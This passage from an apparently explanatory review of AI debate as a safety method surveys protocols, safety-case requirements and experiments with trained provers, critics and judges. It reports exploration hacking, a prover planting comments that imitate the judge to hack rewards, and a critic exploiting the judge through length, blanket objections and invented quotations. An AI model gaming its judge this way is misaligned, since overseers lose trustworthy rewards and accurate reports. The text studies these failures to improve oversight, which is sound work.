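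The rule's main drawback is that it rejects some true claims, and some important claims are fragile by nature. To show that a program has a security hole, a prover only has to name it, which has a value of 1. To show that there is no hole by going through the program's parts, the prover needs every part to be safe. The rule therefore makes it much easier to report a fault than to show that there is none. That may be acceptable when approving a dangerous program is much worse than rejecting a safe one, but it is a serious problem if almost every useful program would fail.

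When a critic wins by objecting that an argument is too fragile, the judge at least knows why the prover lost and can treat the question as undecided. The objection must still count as a loss for the prover. If it counted as a draw, a prover with a false claim could avoid losing by choosing a fragile argument on purpose.

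## Do trained players behave as the theorems require?

The guarantees for debate apply to players who have already found good strategies. Developers would have to find these strategies by training language models over many debates, making moves that earned high rewards more likely. Language models do learn to win debates this way, but they may be able to win a real training game without the honest play that the theorems predict.

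### What training would have to achieve

In the estimator protocol, where the critic gives probabilities and the prover picks the next subclaim, the critic has to respond almost as well as possible to whatever strategy the prover uses. If the critic adapts too slowly, a dishonest prover may earn more than an honest one, and training will then reinforce dishonesty. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating the critic several times for each prover update.

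The theorem guarantees that the prover is right on more than 95% of questions only if neither player could gain more than 0.01 points on average by changing strategy. With ρ = 2 and six rounds, a single bet in the last round can be worth more than 60 points, so a developer would need a great many debates to detect a gain of 0.01 points.

UK AISI's safety case sketch sets out what a developer would have to establish before relying on debate:

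| What the developer must show | Evidence available or proposed |
|---|---|
| Models of realistic size can play the equilibrium | A mathematical proof for the chosen protocol |
| Training has stopped improving the players | Rewards that have levelled off |
| Training can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time | Weak: a result about games small enough to list every strategy |
| The models haven't avoided strategies that would earn more | No reliable method yet |
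| Human judges make few systematic errors | Trial debates on questions with known answers |
| Small errors in the subclaims don't change the conclusion | None yet |

The fourth row concerns what UK AISI calls exploration hacking. A model might be able to make a good counterargument but never use it in training, so that training can't reinforce it. Rewards would level off as usual, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the players had reached an equilibrium. One proposed check is to freeze the prover and train the critic further. If the prover's reward hardly falls, the critic probably couldn't have replied much better. But this check could fail if the critic also withholds good replies during the extra training.

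Even if a developer establishes all this, the models may behave differently once people start using them. UK AISI proposes to keep training them during use, and to use them only where a few wrong answers can't do much harm.

### Training a prover and an estimator

The first attempt to train language models in the estimator protocol failed. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) used multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of up to several thousand words. The prover defended the claim that a particular answer was right and split it into subclaims. Stronger commercial models acted as the judge, checking each final subclaim several times and taking the majority verdict.

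The prover and critic started as copies of the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After each batch of debates, Guan and Hou trained the critic to lower its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability for a subclaim and the right answer, 1 or 0. A critic that always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. They updated the prover only after every fifth batch, so it had 20 updates in a run of 100 batches. These updates used reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

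Neither player clearly improved. The critic's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its Brier score kept fluctuating. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour stayed close to the original model's. Models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did no better, although the larger one trained for four days. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and the critic gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

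Guan and Hou call this an "incentive–optimization mismatch", meaning that a game may reward honesty at equilibrium without giving the players a way to learn it. In their account, the problems made each other worse because incoherent subclaims were hard to judge, so the critic learned from unreliable answers and its probabilities gave the prover little useful feedback.

I think the experiment tests one way of training the players more than it tests the protocol. The theorem assumes that the prover can answer its own subclaims and that the critic replies well, and neither was true of these models. According to the abstract, the players converged to strategies that exploit the critic's weaknesses, but the prover hardly changed, so it can't have learned to exploit much.

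The training also departed from the protocol. Guan and Hou rewarded the critic for matching the judge's answers, whereas in the protocol the critic loses whatever the prover gains. Their method requires the judge to label the subclaims used in training, which is work that debate is meant to save. They also let the critic give a separate probability for each subclaim instead of the joint distribution the protocol requires.

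Guan and Hou argue that the failure is structural and not a result of scale, but they list small models and limited computing power among its likely causes. They describe two systems for comparison, one that answers directly and one that uses ordinary recursive debate, but give no results for either, so we can't tell whether the estimator's rules made learning harder. The debates were also too shallow to test whether the rules prevent obfuscated arguments.

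They propose fixing one problem at a time as a next step. They would first use subclaims that a program can check, then train the critic until its probabilities are reliable, and only then let the prover learn against it. A failure after that would be much stronger evidence against the protocol.

### Who may talk to whom

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, trained the judge as well as the other players, and compared several rules about who may send messages to whom:

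- One prover sends the judge a single message.
- One prover answers the judge's questions over several rounds.
- Two provers answer the judge's questions but can't see each other's conversations.
- A prover and a critic debate in front of the judge.

They prove that, with one prover and several rounds, the strategies that form a valid interactive proof are exactly those in an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium with the judge as leader. The judge has to commit first because a sound way of asking questions must work against every prover. In the estimator protocol, the prover leads instead.

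The first task was to decide whether two networks of about ten points have the same structure. The judge can pick a point in one network and ask the prover to find the matching point in the other. With a single prover and several rounds, the judge learned the task almost perfectly. The other rules brought no improvement. A judge who can't send messages can't ask for the matching point, and Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the method is harder to learn with two other players. In theory, two separate provers can prove more than a single prover can, but that didn't help the judge learn here.

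The second task was to decide whether a Python program does what its description says. For each problem, the researchers took two human-written solutions and had a model insert a subtle bug into one of them. GPT-4o played the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini played the judge. A judge that could question one prover or two separate ones was around 11% more accurate than a judge trained alone. The other rules produced smaller gains.

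Average accuracy can hide programs on which the prover always fools the judge. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore repeated each test ten times and counted the programs that the judge got wrong every time. The judge with two separate provers had the fewest such programs.

These comparisons also depend on the training method. At first the researchers trained the models only on conversations that ended in a correct verdict. The debate judge and the judge working alone initially rejected most programs, so they learned mainly from correct rejections and then accepted even fewer. When the researchers replaced some of the judge's guesses with the right answers, the judge working alone became much more accurate, so part of the original 11% gain probably came from a poorly trained baseline. Under the new method, debate was also particularly effective at reducing the number of programs that the judge always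 got wrong.

Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge a gap between their theory and their experiments. The theorem concerns the worst case and a judge who commits to a strategy first, but they trained for average performance and didn't use the methods they describe for finding a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Training against a judge who makes mistakes

If the judge makes mistakes, training rewards the prover for finding them. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, using a model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family. The judge was a weaker model, Flash Lite, which stayed fixed throughout. The prover solved a mathematics problem, and a critic argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. For example, if six votes favoured the prover, it got 0.75 points and the critic got 0.25.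 The researchers used the known correct answers only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the prover learned to write solutions containing comments that seemed to come from the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the prover's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one. Training directly on the right answers gave 77.3%.

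Peak accuracy differs only slightly, but with a critic the accuracy also stayed near its peak. This matters because debate is meant for questions whose answers the developers don't know, so they couldn't see accuracy start to fall and wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When it could write as much as it liked, it won almost every debate by writing at length, so Kenton and colleagues limited it to between 50 and 150 words. It earned points only when the judge voted against the prover, so it learned to object to nearly everything, even when told to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely later.

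With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the prover of misreading the problem. Letting the prover reply made the judge's verdicts more accurate, and the prover's accuracy rose almost to the level reached with the stronger judge. In this setting, having the last word gave the critic an advantage.

Kenton and colleagues trained the same model in both roles at once, so neither player led. To see whether the players were still learning, they matched provers and critics from different stages of training. The critic seemed to stop improving about 25% of the way through training and the prover about 40%, and the players didn't seem to be cycling through the same strategies. This suggests that training had settled. But this test compares only strategies that training produced, so it can't rule out a better reply.

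In a separate experiment, the researchers used the right answers to train the critic. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge. A prover can therefore win with a false claim even if the critic identifies it as false, because the judge may not accept the objection.

In a 2026 experiment that involved no training, the research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic needs to be trained at all. For each of 28 questions about programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, the researchers generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a judge score every pair of solution and critique. The scores let them calculate what would happen if the prover submitted the best of several solutions and the critic submitted the best of several critiques.

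On the programming questions, choosing the solution the judge liked best made the prover win more often but made its answers less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. Choosing the best of the critic's ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference, though the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. In preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues, however, critics that never learned did no better than having no critic. One possible reason is that a prover in training can learn a trick on one question and use it on others, which isn't possible when choosing among fixed answers.

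Choosing the best of several solutions in this way resembles rewinding the judge, because the prover gets several attempts and the judge remembers none of them. Training against a judge that never changes has a similar effect over thousands of debates. This may be why a judge who is right most of the time in a single debate can still be a poor guide for training.

These experiments cover three of the unequal powers: choosing the next subclaim, having the last word, and questioning a second prover separately. Questioning a second prover is close to cross-examination, but nobody seems to have published a test in which a trained critic questions a fresh copy of the prover. None of these experiments lets a trained player take back moves or lets the critic object that an argument is too fragile.

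### Can the judge serve as an oracle?

Early experiments compared debate with a single adviser who argues for one answer, which may be wrong. Many used QuALITY with a judge who could see only short quotes from the passage, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) trained debaters on this task by having them play against themselves. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk that covers this work, judges became more accurate as the debaters got stronger, but did not become more accurate as a single adviser got stronger. Kenton and colleagues note that results were more mixed when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

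Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate did better than a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) studied judges who already had an opinion. It involved 507 people and ten unfamiliar scientific and technical topics, such as mirror life. In each condition, about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

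Debate raised participants' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). This is good evidence that people can correct their beliefs by reading a debate, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% they would get by guessing. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate did not raise accuracy further.

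AI judges had mixed results. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, but the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this drop could be due to chance. When the researchers instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, its accuracy was 13.1% before the debate and 8.1% after it.

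Panels of seven AI judges did no better than panels of three. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate, those in the minority tended to switch to the majority's answer. In panels of three, a lone judge with the correct answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while a lone judge with the wrong answer switched to the correct one 17.7% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the pattern reversed.

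AI judges have done better than people in other experiments. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), AI judges that played the part of particular people were 78.5% accurate with debate, compared with 70.1% for human judges. So the October study doesn't show that people are generally better judges than AI models.

These studies don't directly measure how reliable the oracle in the theorems would be. Their judges decided the whole question after reading both sides, whereas the judge in the theorems decides only one small claim at the end. People may be much better at that, but the theorems require the judge to be right, and even occasional errors can have serious consequences.

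In the earlier example of an honest prover's bets, the critic gave the last subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the stake was 4. When the judge confirmed that the subclaim was true, the prover gained 0.4 points. If the judge is right about such claims only 90% of the time, the prover gains nothing on average from this bet, because 0.9 is an accurate forecast of the judge's answer. The prover can then count on a total of only 0.6 points instead of 1.

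With three judges whose errors are independent, the majority is right 97.2% of the time, and the average gain from the last bet recovers to about 0.29 points. But if all three reject the subclaim because they share a false belief, the prover loses 3.6 points on that bet, and adding more judges with that belief won't help.
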